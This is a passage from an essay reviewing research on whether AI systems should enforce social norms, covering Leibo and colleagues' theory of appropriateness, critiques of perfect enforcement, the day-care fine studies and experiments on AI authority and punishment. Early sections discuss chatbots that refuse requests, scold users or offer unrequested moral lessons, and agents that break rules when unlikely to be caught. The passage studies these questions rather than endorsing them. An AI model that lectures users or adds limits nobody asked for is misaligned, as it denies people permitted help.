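The research described so far concerns agents that learn norms from others. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) also consider when a machine should correct a person. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their theory draws heavily on Hadfield's work. They hold that societies do not depend on shared values. People live together despite deep disagreement because they have ways of settling conflicts, including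 a shared sense of what is appropriate. Among strangers, appropriate conduct depends on norms, which exist where a group customarily approves of some conduct and disapproves of other conduct. Leibo and colleagues count approval as a sanction, whereas the sanctions discussed here are penalties.

Leibo and colleagues begin with people sanctioning machines. A forum's chatbot could learn what the forum accepts from being rebuked and from watching members rebuke one another. This requires care over whom it learns from. In 2016, a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to use offensive language. The researchers suggest checking whether a user is a trustworthy guide to the norm, and waiting to use a newly learned norm until it has passed tests.

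Leibo and colleagues then ask whether AI systems should also sanction people, which would make sanctioning what they call bidirectional. Their main example is an artificial teacher with a class of young children. Some children will be disruptive, and correcting them is part of a teacher's job. They find it plausible that children would learn how to behave from such corrections, provided the designer gets the occasion, severity and frequency right.

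For human users more generally, they consider four light sanctions:

- explaining what appropriate language would look like;
- mildly scolding someone who asks, for example, how to bully a friend;
- refusing to answer, which some users feel as a rebuke;
- giving the user's conduct an approving or disapproving vote, which only the user need see.

Chatbots already enforce some norms when they refuse requests, challenge a user's premises or offer unrequested moral lessons. They also judge third parties, such as politicians, when users ask about them. Leibo and colleagues expect such judgements to influence a culture's idea of proper behaviour if enough people read them.

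They advise developers to consider the effects of these sanctions but to give even more weight to whether people see them as legitimate, meaning whether those with less power find a powerful body's actions appropriate. They give legitimacy this weight because, in their theory, a society can survive disagreement as long as those who lose a decision accept how it was made. Likewise, a chatbot's reproach conveys a community's norm only to someone who accepts that the chatbot may speak for the community. Anyone else learns what the company behind the chatbot dislikes, and may resent being told. This fits the finding of Chen and colleagues that onlookers inferred more about a norm from a disinterested punisher than from the injured party, though all the punishers in that study appeared to be human.

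Leibo and colleagues regard a sound process for deciding what to sanction as a minimum condition. They imagine a government that requires every chatbot to rebuke impolite speech, which they consider close to dystopian in a liberal democracy. For the opposing argument, they cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends deliberate attempts by elected governments to change norms, such as campaigns against smoking, if the change leaves nobody worse off. Leibo and colleagues remain uneasy, and admit that their own society's norms may explain why.

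### Does skill at reading norms confer a right to enforce them?

An anthropologist may know a village's rules as well as anyone born there and still have no right to scold the villagers, because that right depends on a person's place in the group. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, those who punish are members of the group. They give something up to do it, and others can punish them in turn. An AI system that imposes sanctions but is not subject to any is closer to an outside police force than to a participant.

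Hadfield and her co-authors do not claim that competence is enough. They imagine agents applying labels that people have settled through procedures they control, not acting as citizens with political views of their own. This is a good reply for the purchasing agent, because the retailer belongs to the community and may refuse to deal with a cheat, and the agent only carries out that refusal. It is less convincing for a chatbot that scolds its own user, because a distant developer usually decides what it should scold. Leibo and colleagues come closer to an answer there, since their chatbot would also learn from its users' objections.

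That answer requires sanctions to work on machines, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) doubts that they reliably will. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, very capable agents may be impossible to disable, and an agent's motives may differ so much from a person's that the threat of a penalty does not deter it. These doubts challenge the assumption that the model fits any agent with goals. One possible remedy is to cut offending agents off from what they need. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes "digital outlaws" that lose access to the best underlying models and cannot trade with systems that obey the rules. But exclusion achieves little if the operator can create a new agent, a problem the paper leaves as a question for governance. Whether agents can usefully sanction one another is a separate empirical question.

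*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that a system built to maximise a single score cannot have "normative standing" at all, because it weighs a norm against other goals and breaks it when they outweigh it. On this view, a being that responds to norms must treat some acts as simply forbidden, and attaching an enormous penalty to them is not enough.

Part of this objection is compatible with the participant view. In its model, agents weigh advantages and disadvantages, and a stable order emerges even if no one finds a rule sacred. People make such trade-offs too. Leibo and colleagues note that someone in a hurry may cut short the customary chat about the weather, knowing that it is rude. The objection is stronger against an agent that is competent but not compliant, since it would drop a rule whenever it was unlikely to be caught. Hadfield and her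 co-authors have a way to measure that failing, but measuring it is not enough to show engineers how to build an agent without it.

### When communities overlap

Hadfield and Weingast's model requires a single set of labels, but most people belong to several groups at once. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of AI moderators that enforce a rule against slurs so rigidly that they ban members of minorities who have reclaimed those words. Leibo and colleagues mention that automated measures score drag queens' affectionate insults as highly toxic. In each case the smaller group approves of what the larger one seems to forbid, and a moderator that considers only the larger group's sanctions will punish people for following their own group's norms.

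Hadfield and her co-authors reply that a higher institution can decide which group's labels apply where. Under the American constitution, a religious community may shun a member who dresses immodestly but may not beat a child. This works if both groups recognise the higher institution, but two online communities in different countries may not recognise a common one.

Leibo and colleagues propose reducing the number of conflicts by giving each community its own AI. Developers would adapt a common base model for a comedy club, a kindergarten or a religious forum, and people could leave a community whose rules they disliked. An AI inside a drag forum could interpret an insult correctly without knowing who its users were, because it would have learned from that forum alone.

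Leibo and colleagues recognise two difficulties. Leaving is hard for someone whose friends all stay, so bad rules may not drive people away. Some communities will also want things that others find intolerable, such as an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The company behind the base model must either permit this or forbid it, and forbidding it would impose a label that the group rejects. They do not think any single answer will fit every such case. Their proposal does narrow the problem, since a company that decided only what no community may do would have far fewer disputes to settle than one that decided what counts as rude in all of them.

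## The case that machine enforcement damages norms

Critics of machine enforcement believe it could damage the norms behind a community's rules even if the community chose those rules itself and the machine applied them without mistakes. They think the norms could become harder to revise, narrower in meaning or less binding on people's consciences. Most of these critics are legal scholars who write about laws, and some of their arguments need adjusting to fit unwritten norms.

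### Leaving room to break a rule

*Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008) is about devices that their makers can still control after selling them. Stanford CIS (2010), an internet law centre, summarises Zittrain's worry that near-total enforcement through such devices could make errors permanent, discourage creative uses and disturb the balance between citizens and the state. The centre adds that nobody can practise civil disobedience when the forbidden act is impossible. Rosa Parks, for example, could not have broken the rule if the bus itself had enforced segregation.

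Violations can help a society change its rules, even though most are not protests. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, argues that widespread violation can reveal that a rule is no longer fair. Many Western countries, for example, stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and many have since repealed them. Custers compares this with evolution, in which most mutations do no good but a species without variation cannot adapt. Once technology flags every violation, officials find it harder to let an outdated rule lapse. Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, similarly expects perfect enforcement to make it harder to "gain the momentum needed to bring about changes to unjust or unwise laws", as quoted by the legal philosopher Günther (2026) in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*.

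This argument is stronger for social norms than for laws. A parliament can repeal a law that everybody obeys, but no institution can repeal a norm, which often fades because people break it and discover that others don't mind. Suppose the members of an online forum have gradually stopped caring about mild swearing. If a filter deletes every swear word before anyone reads it, the members never see someone swear without being criticised, and each may go on believing that the others disapprove.

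Strict enforcement can also change what an existing rule demands. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, points out that lawmakers sometimes write a rule stricter than the conduct they want because they expect people to break it. If they want traffic to move at 60 and expect drivers to exceed any limit by 10, they post a limit of 50. A camera that fines drivers at 51 then enforces a lower limit than the lawmakers wanted. Oei and Ring, in *Falling Short in the Data Age*, describe informal spaces in which the law lets people "fall short" of its formal requirements. Thomas (2024) goes further and argues that the state has a duty to leave some law unenforced, even when the law is just and enforcement is affordable, although other considerations can override this duty.

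The argument for loose enforcement applies only to rules that may turn out to be wrong. Stanford CIS asks whether people who could make murder impossible would really decline to. The difficulty is that nobody has a complete list, in advance, of the rules that may turn out to be wrong.

Open protest also requires less leniency than the example of Rosa Parks suggests. Police arrested her, and the arrest helped to start a boycott. Protesters need to be able to break a rule, but they don't need to escape punishment. Strict enforcement can also provoke opposition to a rule. Custers mentions that supporters of a ban on traffic cameras in Iowa wanted drivers to have "a sporting chance" of escaping a fine. Cato Institute (2023) published a brief on the political drawbacks of using smart meters to enforce watering rules in Fresno, California.

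A more serious problem with loose enforcement is that it may not benefit everyone. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, cite evidence that police officers disproportionately record speeds just below the point where the penalty rises. They list some of the same research among studies of discrimination in policing. Officers who are free to do this favour can also refuse it to drivers they dislike. People who receive the leniency then have little reason to campaign against the rule, which still applies in full to everyone else.

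Designers can instead build tolerance into a system and offer it to everyone on the same terms. A camera can ignore small excesses, and a forum can answer a member's first violation with a warning. A system can also act on a random sample of the violations it detects. With the gain of 10 and sanction of 40 used earlier, punishing 30% of violations creates an expected sanction of 12, which exceeds the gain and would deter someone who cares only about the payoff. Seven in ten violations would still go unpunished, so people with a strong reason to break the rule could sometimes do so without penalty.

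Each method has a drawback. Drivers who learn of a margin may treat it as the real limit, and *The cost of noise* suggests that uncertain punishment holds back the development of norms. Random checks may therefore suit an established rule better than one that people are still learning. Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) also treat how much to enforce as a design question. They expect automation to increase traffic enforcement dramatically, and they propose principles for an alternative.

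### Turning "be considerate" into a checkable rule

Passengers in a quiet train carriage are supposed to be considerate, and they work out what this means as they go. Most would forgive a parent whose baby is screaming. A simple program needs a rule based on something it can measure, such as a ban on sounds above 60 decibels that last more than ten seconds. It would fine the parent but not a passenger who mutters insults at her. If people adjust to the fine, they will learn to keep their noise under the limit and may become less attentive to one another.

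Günther connects this problem to a change in what people mean by a rule. Drawing on the historian Lorraine Daston, he explains that rules were once understood as models, which people had to adapt to each situation using judgement. This idea gave way to an ideal of rules as algorithms, with steps so small and clear that a machine could carry them out.

AI could take this further by giving each person a separate rule. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett call such a rule a microdirective. A legislature would set only a goal, such as safe traffic, and software would turn it into an exact instruction for one person at a given moment. In their example, a driver with twelve years' experience receives a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m.

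Such a limit might be safer and fairer than a single limit for everyone. Günther objects that only the state would know what it had told each citizen to do, so people could no longer put themselves in one another's position, and solidarity would break down. Microdirectives might control traffic very well, but they could not be social norms under Bicchieri's definition, which requires people to know a common rule and to believe that others follow it. A driver who saw another car pass at 58 would not know whether its driver was breaking a rule, so she would have no basis for disapproving of him or expecting anything of him.

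The general complaint about precision is less convincing now than it was for older software. A language model can assess whether a message is considerate without turning "considerate" into a measurement. Custers calls it overly simplistic to assume that technology is always mechanical, and suggests that a learning system could learn to recognise ambulances, or a driver rushing to hospital. He still considers current systems far from able to do a judge's work. A model that applies a vague standard also creates a new problem, because people cannot read its standard the way they can read a rule.

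Precise rules have their own advantages. Someone accused of breaking one can point to its wording, and a newcomer can learn it without first offending anyone. People with influence can easily stretch a word like "inconsiderate" to cover those they dislike. A published rule may be easier to contest than a habit if people can find out who wrote it and how to object, which Custers notes is often unclear online. People must also know what the rule is. Gauriot and Wisniewska cite a survey in Queensland, Australia, in which two thirds of drivers could not identify the lowest speeding bracket a year after the state had changed it.

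### When a fine becomes a price

A sanction may also make people feel less obliged to follow a rule. The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract did not mention a penalty for lateness.

For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (then a little under $3) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents paid the fines with their monthly fees, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who stayed behind. At the start of the seventeenth week, the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

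| Period | Late arrivals per centre per week, six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per centre per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended, though a further rise in the last four weeks was not statistically significant. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time the further rise after the fine ended was statistically significant. Families that had often been late before the fine increased their lateness the most.

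The title of the first study suggests one explanation. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour and had been careful not to abuse it. The fine made it look like a service they could buy as often as they liked, and they kept thinking of it that way when the price fell to zero.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer explanations that don't involve norms. Parents had not known what repeated lateness might lead to, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. They may have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and withdrawing it would not have restored the fear. Waiting for a second child is also little extra trouble for a teacher who is already waiting for one, so parents may have felt freer to be late when others were. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the explanation based on information or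 the one based on norms was correct. The case against machine enforcement depends on the fine having weakened parents' sense of duty. If parents merely learned that the centre was lenient, a clear and sufficiently large penalty would have solved the problem.

In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) tried to isolate the price effect. Participants accepted payment for a task, and anyone who then failed to do it left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine, some a low fine, and some a fine proportional to the extra work. The fines went to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but fines made selfish participants more likely to do the task and those who cared about others less likely to. When the fine went to the experimenters instead, so that it could not look like compensation, the participants who cared about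 others complied more.

This is good evidence that a price effect exists, and it suggests that not paying fines to the people harmed by the violation could prevent it. It also shows that the effect may cancel out across a whole group. In other settings, fines simply deter. *Social distancing in networks* (2020) reports an online experiment in which fines clearly increased social distancing among Americans, while informational messages had only a marginal effect. In a survey, people who read about a day-care fine also expected to be late less often, although such predictions are weaker evidence than actual behavior.

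A penalty that can't be settled with money is harder to treat as a price. In July 2022, Queensland raised all its speeding fines. For drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the fine rose from 183 to 431 Australian dollars, and the penalty points rose from one to three. A driver who collects 12 points in three years may lose their licence. Gauriot and Wisniewska used fixed speed camera records to compare drivers caught shortly before and shortly after the change. In the 11–12 km/h band, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. They found no comparable drop in the bands where only the fine had risen.

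The points probably account for much of this difference, but the fine also rose by a larger proportion in that band than in the others, so the comparison does not fully separate their effects. It also does not test whether drivers thought of the fine as a price. The points also led more car owners to name somebody else as the driver where mobile cameras often failed to show who was driving.

None of these experiments compared a machine with a human enforcer. The day-care result is relevant to machines because parents could be sure that the centre would notice every late arrival. An automatic fine is equally predictable and comes with no reproach, so it may seem even more like a bill. A designer could reduce this risk by explaining whom the violation harms and by responding to repeated violations with something other than a larger fine.

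### Compliance without a choice

Some technology makes violations impossible. A speed bump lets the driver decide whether to slow down, as Günther observes, but a control module in the car can keep it within the speed limit whatever the driver wants. Rich (2013) calls this "digital preemption", quoting a definition of the term as programming a device so that nobody can use it to break the law.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword objects that a moral community needs members who do the right thing because it is right, and that people cannot show that they do so if they have no alternative. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, distinguishes technology that discourages an act from technology that makes it impossible. Law normally leaves people able to disobey and then defend themselves in court, but a device that makes the act impossible removes both opportunities.

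Günther similarly holds that a norm, unlike a program, guides people who understand it and could do otherwise, and that a society holds them responsible because they have that freedom. He predicts that people who no longer have to judge and restrain themselves will gradually lose the ability to do so, which he calls moral atrophy, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. They may also lose the ability to criticise the rules that govern them.

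The harm from preserving this freedom often falls on other people. A pedestrian's claim to safety is stronger than a drunk driver's claim to a chance to show self-restraint. Günther admits that it would be hard to object publicly to a car that won't start for a drunk driver. He considers it a question of degree, and sees the danger in technology replacing responsibility across most of life.

People can also choose to be prevented from doing something. Günther gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Members of a forum who vote to install a filter bind themselves in a similar way. Their vote expresses a commitment to civility, even though their later posts cannot. This reply is weaker for members who voted against the filter or joined later, unless they can reopen the question.

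### Whether a machine can blame

Philosophers distinguish between whether someone deserves blame and whether a particular person has the standing to blame them. Standing entitles a person to make the accusation and to expect an answer. If a habitual liar scolds a friend for lying, the accusation may be true, but the friend can fairly reply that the liar is in no position to make it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen wrote that critics can lose standing by having done something similar themselves or by sharing responsibility for the wrong. Others add that a critic may lack standing because the matter is none of their business.

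A machine is not a hypocrite, so the objection to machine enforcement needs a different basis. One possibility is that blame belongs to a relationship in which each side can hold the other to account. A neighbour who complains about noise will have to keep quiet herself, may lose a friend by complaining, and must live in the building if standards collapse. A moderation system faces none of this. Günther similarly argues that legal judgement must be "role-reversible", meaning that the one who judges must be able to take the place of the one who has to answer. He is defending an idea of citizenship, so applying his requirement to a machine's reproach extends his argument.

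Anyone who accepts this requirement must explain why outsiders can condemn cruelty in a country where they will never live. A sanction also does not have to express blame. An automatic parking charge, for example, requires only the legal authority of whoever installed the machine. The argument therefore counts mainly against a system built to scold people or to present its judgments as a community's. Even then, the people behind the system may have the standing it lacks. Tennis players can accept an electronic line call because their sport adopted the device, but forum members may not accept a rebuke that a distant company designed.

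The study by Chen and colleagues suggests that detachment may even help when the purpose is to teach a rule. But the uninvolved critic in that study was apparently a person, who might have had to answer for the remark.

### When people leave correction to the machine

A machine may also discourage people from correcting one another. Someone who believes that a system will deal with an insult has less reason to risk a quarrel over it. Andreoni and Gee's experiment offers some support for this, since players largely stopped punishing one another once they had paid for a mechanism to do it. This was a benefit in that game because punishment between players had been expensive and the mechanism covered everything they did.

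An enforcement system covers only part of ordinary life. Suppose members of a forum rebuke 30% of insults and a new system catches 60%. If the members then stop intervening, the forum still corrects twice as many insults as before. But if they also lose the habit at work and at home, where the system doesn't operate, the share corrected there could fall from 30% towards zero. The forum would have the same problem if the system failed.

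Official enforcement can also have the opposite effect. Mulder and colleagues found that people were more willing to confront someone when a law backed the norm, perhaps because they took the law as a sign that others agreed. A machine might reassure members in the same way if it marked a violation and left the response to them, but they can't respond to a violation that it silently deletes.

### Which of these disputes could experiments settle?

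Researchers could test several of these arguments. To test for moral atrophy, they could prevent violations in some groups but not in others, then remove the restriction and compare how people behave. In the same experiment, they could measure whether members had stopped correcting one another, both inside the system and in a setting it never covered. The day-care studies used a similar design, with a period of observation after the fine ended. To test the price effect, researchers would also have to vary whether a person or a machine imposed the fine.

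The claim about revising rules is harder to test because norms may take years to change. In a laboratory version, researchers could give groups a rule that starts out useful and later becomes harmful, let them vote on it at intervals, and vary the share of violations that the system punishes. If groups under near-total enforcement kept the harmful rule longer, that would support Custers. If they repealed it sooner because everyone felt the harm, that would support the reply that strict enforcement exposes bad rules.

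Other disagreements would remain whatever the studies found. A survey can show whether people accept a machine's reproach, but a philosopher who thinks blame requires standing could still say they are wrong to accept it. An experiment might show that people who were unable to cheat remain honest afterwards. That would disprove the prediction of atrophy, but not Brownsword's claim that their earlier compliance had no moral value.

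What counts as damage depends on how norms are defined. In Bicchieri's account, a machine damages a norm if it weakens people's expectations of one another or their willingness to act on those expectations, and researchers can measure both. Brennan and his co-authors hold that the main function of norms is to let people hold one another accountable. If a machine took over that work completely, a norm could lose its main function even if everyone still obeyed it.

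## Do people treat a machine's rule or punishment like a person's?

People may treat a machine's rule or punishment like a person's in some respects and not in others. A driver might slow down for a speed camera as readily as for a police officer and think its fines fair, yet feel no shame when it catches her. The case for letting machines enforce norms depends mainly on whether people obey the machines and whether the penalties deter them. The participant view also requires people to accept that a machine is entitled to sanction them. Critics care most about whether a machine's sanctions carry a moral message.

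### Authority

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people follow an arbitrary rule less readily when it comes from an AI. The 977 American participants each saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents apiece. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen became a plus before pressing. Participants did not know beforehand how long this would take. It took 12 seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20 of a possible $2. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody.

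The researchers told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and told 490 others that a fellow American on Prolific, the recruitment platform, had. Both statements had some basis in an earlier pilot, in which 28% of 291 Prolific users said they would impose the rule and ChatGPT said it would in 45 of 100 separate chats.

Compliance was 64.3% when the rule was attributed to ChatGPT and 63.9% when it was attributed to a person. The researchers had predicted that people would obey the person more. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, so they also tested whether the gap could be larger than 6.7 percentage points, their threshold for a difference that matters. The data ruled out a gap that large.

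Participants also had similar social expectations under the two rules. They guessed that 68% of others had followed ChatGPT's rule and 67% the person's. They then said whether they would comply if different shares of others disapproved of a violation. From the lowest to the highest level of disapproval, stated compliance rose from 44% to 74% under ChatGPT's rule and from 44% to 80% under the person's. The two groups did not differ significantly at any level. These answers matter more than the headline figures because social norms depend on such expectations.

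However, participants did not feel close to ChatGPT. They rated their closeness to it at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 5.7 for a fellow Prolific user. Within each group, those who felt closer to the rule setter were more willing to comply at every level of disapproval. When hardly anyone disapproved, 51% of the half who felt closer to ChatGPT would follow its rule, compared with 37% of the other half. When nearly everyone disapproved, the figures were 82% and 66%. Suri and colleagues say that closer participants conditioned their behaviour more strongly on expectations, but compliance rose by about 30 points in both halves, so closeness was associated more with higher compliance overall than with a stronger response to other people. Closeness made no statistically significant difference in the coin task itself. The researchers also measured it afterwards, so obeying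 may have made some participants feel closer.

People may have complied equally because they grant an AI the same authority as a person, or because they don't care who sets a rule this trivial. Related work by the same team favours the second explanation, since compliance hardly changed when the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally or a political opponent. Any authority the rule had may also have come from the researcher's instructions, where all participants read it.

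The experiment tested rules but not punishments. Someone may follow a chatbot's harmless instruction but still object if the chatbot fines them for ignoring one. Suri and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with rules about fairness, discrimination or safety, where people may care more about who is responsible.

### Deterrence

Under the deterrence condition, *p* × *s* > *g*, a sanction deters when its probability times its size exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Who imposes it doesn't matter, so a fine of 40 counts the same from a machine as from a person. If people are more or less deterred by a machine, they may be assuming that it catches more or fewer violators or sets different penalties, or the sanction may affect them through something other than its size.

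Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, surveyed 209 people, whom students had recruited among classmates, friends and relatives. Each participant read about one of two offences and a sentence attributed to either a judge or an AI program. One offender refused to pick up a dog's waste and received two hours of community service. The other set fire to dry grass, burned ten hectares of old forest and received a year in prison. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the sanction would discourage people from committing the offence.

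For dog waste, the AI's sentence scored 5.1 and the judge's 3.8, a large and statistically significant difference. For arson, the AI's sentence scored 3.9 and the judge's 4.4, but the difference was not significant. Perceived fairness did not explain the result for dog waste, because participants found the two sentences about equally fair.

Grolleau and colleagues suggest that people value a machine's consistency when the offence is minor and routine. Arson carries more moral weight, and people may think that a human judge can better express society's condemnation. The researchers call this explanation speculative and offer another. Participants may have believed that almost everyone is either firmly unwilling or determined to start a fire, so that the choice of judge would change few minds. The two cases also differed in harm and penalty, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of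 moral weight.

The survey also measured people's beliefs about what would deter others, which are a poor substitute for observed behaviour. But these beliefs still bear on norms. Someone who believes that a sentence will stop her neighbours from leaving dog waste on the pavement has a descriptive expectation about them. An AI that merely seemed to deter others could therefore strengthen a norm, though the survey did not test this.

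### Fairness

In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) let people who had broken a rule choose whether a computer or a person would punish them. Participants played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of five, with new groups each round. Four players received 200 points each, and every point they contributed returned half a point to each of the four. The fifth was an observer who contributed nothing. Any of these four players who contributed fewer than 200 points always lost points as a penalty, and chose after contributing whether the computer or the observer would impose it.

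In one version, the computer and the observer both had to follow a published table. In another, each shortfall had two possible penalties. For example, a player who had contributed 100 points would lose 95 or 150. The computer picked one at random, while the observer could choose. In a third version, violators did not know the penalties beforehand.

Violators preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be and had contributed much less than they should have. They could have made this choice without trusting machines. In the version with two penalties, someone who had contributed nothing would lose 195 or 250 points. If she expected an angry observer to take 250, the computer's coin toss gave her a better chance of losing only 195. A player who had kept back only a little had more reason to hope the observer would be lenient.

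Violators mostly gave similar fairness ratings to punishments from the computer and from the observer. The exception was the version with two penalties, where they rated a mild penalty as fairer when an observer had chosen it than when the computer had drawn it at random. Violators also rated a severe penalty as less fair when an observer could have been lenient than when the table had left the observer no choice. People thus seem to judge the decision behind a penalty as well as its size. Markussen and colleagues explained their players' reluctance to punish in a similar way.

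The experiment does not show whether a person or a machine deters violations better, because violators chose their punisher only after deciding how much to contribute. The computer also could not show mercy, whereas a language model could weigh an excuse and reduce a penalty. People might then judge its leniency and harshness more like they judge a person's.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. The cases ranged from consumer refunds to bail and imprisonment.

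One likely reason the results differ is that the players in the game had nothing to explain. The computer had an exact record of their contributions, and the rule was fixed. A defendant in a bail hearing, by contrast, wants somebody to listen to his side. Online moderation can resemble either case. An automatic limit on posts per hour requires no hearing, but a member suspended over a disputed joke will probably want one.

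People may prefer an algorithm for some moral decisions. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2022) drew this conclusion from *Ruled by Robots*, Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan's study of redistribution, not punishment. The institute added that people's ratings depended heavily on what the algorithm did, and that an algorithm must apply fairness principles consistently to be accepted.

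*Humans’ Assessment of Robots as Moral Regulators* (Kim and Phillips, 2021) was an early proposal for how a machine could earn acceptance as a punisher, and reported no experiment of its own. It proposed that people would not grant a robot the legitimacy they grant a person, so the robot would have to earn legitimacy by repeatedly punishing in proportion to the offence. After each punishment, the robot would ask uninvolved people whether the penalty was too strong, too weak or about right, and adjust the next one. Since groups disagree about how serious an offence is, the robot could learn a different scale for each group.

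This proposal resembles the participant view. Kim and Phillips concede that the people giving feedback may be biased. They also predict that people will find excessive punishment fairer than lenient punishment for serious offences, as one earlier study of human punishers suggested. A robot that kept adjusting to such opinions could gradually become harsher. In Locci and Massoni's study, violators rated equally mild penalties differently depending on who had chosen them, so a proportionate penalty may not be enough to make a machine seem as fair as a person.

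### Moral message

A fine can work on someone who thinks she did nothing wrong, but a reproach works only if it convinces her that she did. Whether a machine's reproach can convince her depends partly on how morally significant people consider their interactions with the machine.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared how people respond to a human partner and to an artificial one that performs equally well, and combined the results of 146 of them. People trusted both kinds of partner to a similar degree and felt similar control over their own actions. But they behaved less generously towards artificial partners, held them less responsible for outcomes, and showed less moral engagement, a measure that covered moral acts, moral intentions and guilt. The difference in moral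 engagement was small to medium and did not vary significantly between studies. The studies date from 2003 to 2024 and include simple rule-based programs, so most people who are reproached by a chatbot today face a more fluent partner than many participants did.

The guilt in these studies was about how people treated the machine, which is different from the guilt someone may feel when a machine criticises them for wronging another person. For example, a man may feel no guilt about lying to a chatbot but still feel ashamed when it points out that he lied to his sister.

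Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, studied how punishment affects people who believe they are dealing with machines. Nearly 2,000 participants played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. All the players were human, but the researchers told members of some groups that their three partners were machines. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what participants believed about their partners, not from how machines play.

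The game had five versions, and in most of them participants contributed less when they thought their partners were machines.

| What players could see or do after each round | 95% confidence interval for the shortfall with supposed machines, in tokens |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward individual players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
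| Punish individual players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish individual players | −1.5 to 2.3 |

The chance to punish led players to contribute more, by about the same amount whether they thought their partners were people or machines. This is the best evidence here that a penalty from a supposed machine can deter as well as one from a person. Players still contributed less with supposed machines because they had started out less willing to cooperate with them. This gap disappeared only when players could use both rewards and punishments.

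The researchers' explanation is tentative because they looked for it afterwards. When only rewards were available, participants who had received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if to test how little they could give and still earn rewards. They stopped when their partners could also punish them. Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the possibility of punishment seems to have been enough.

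Makovi and colleagues measured contributions, but not guilt, shame or beliefs about what people ought to do. Punishment in their game was a loss of tokens without any message. Their results show that penalties, at least when combined with rewards, can make up for people's weaker concern for supposed machines, but they do not show whether penalties change that concern.

Evidence on spoken reproach is older and comes from studies of robots. In an experiment by Jung, Martelaro and Hinds that Kim and Phillips describe, a robot rebuked a team member who had insulted another, and this could keep the conflict from getting worse. In a study by Jackson, Wen and Williams, participants thought a robot too harsh when its reply to an improper request threatened the person's public image more than the request deserved. This suggests that people take a robot's criticism seriously enough to judge whether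 it is proportionate. But none of the studies described here measured whether an AI's reproach causes shame or guilt, or changes what a person believes is right.

### An experiment that would separate the three views

The most useful experiment still to be run would give people the same sanction from a person and from a machine, then measure what onlookers expect of one another after enforcement ends. Each study so far covers only part of this. Suri and colleagues measured expectations but did not punish anyone. Makovi and colleagues varied the supposed punisher without measuring expectations. Chen, Zeng and Ma showed that onlookers learn about a norm from a sanction, but all their punishers appeared to be human.

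Researchers could start from that last design, in which onlookers see someone criticise a stingy player. They would tell some groups that the sanction came from a person and others that it came from an AI, keeping the words, penalty and error rate the same. A third set of groups would have no sanctions. After several rounds, they would announce that enforcement had ended. Onlookers would then guess how much others would give and how much others thought people should give, with payment for accurate guesses, and decide on their own contribution. A second measurement some weeks later would show whether any effect lasted. Members of some groups should also choose the AI by vote, because its effect may depend on who authorised it.

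Suppose expectations remained equally strong whether a person or a machine had stopped imposing sanctions, and stronger than in groups without sanctions. This would support the case for machine enforcement, since a machine could establish a norm that lasts after its sanctions stop. It would also count against the claim that a machine's sanction cannot convey a moral message, but not against the critics' separate argument that strict enforcement makes rules harder to revise.

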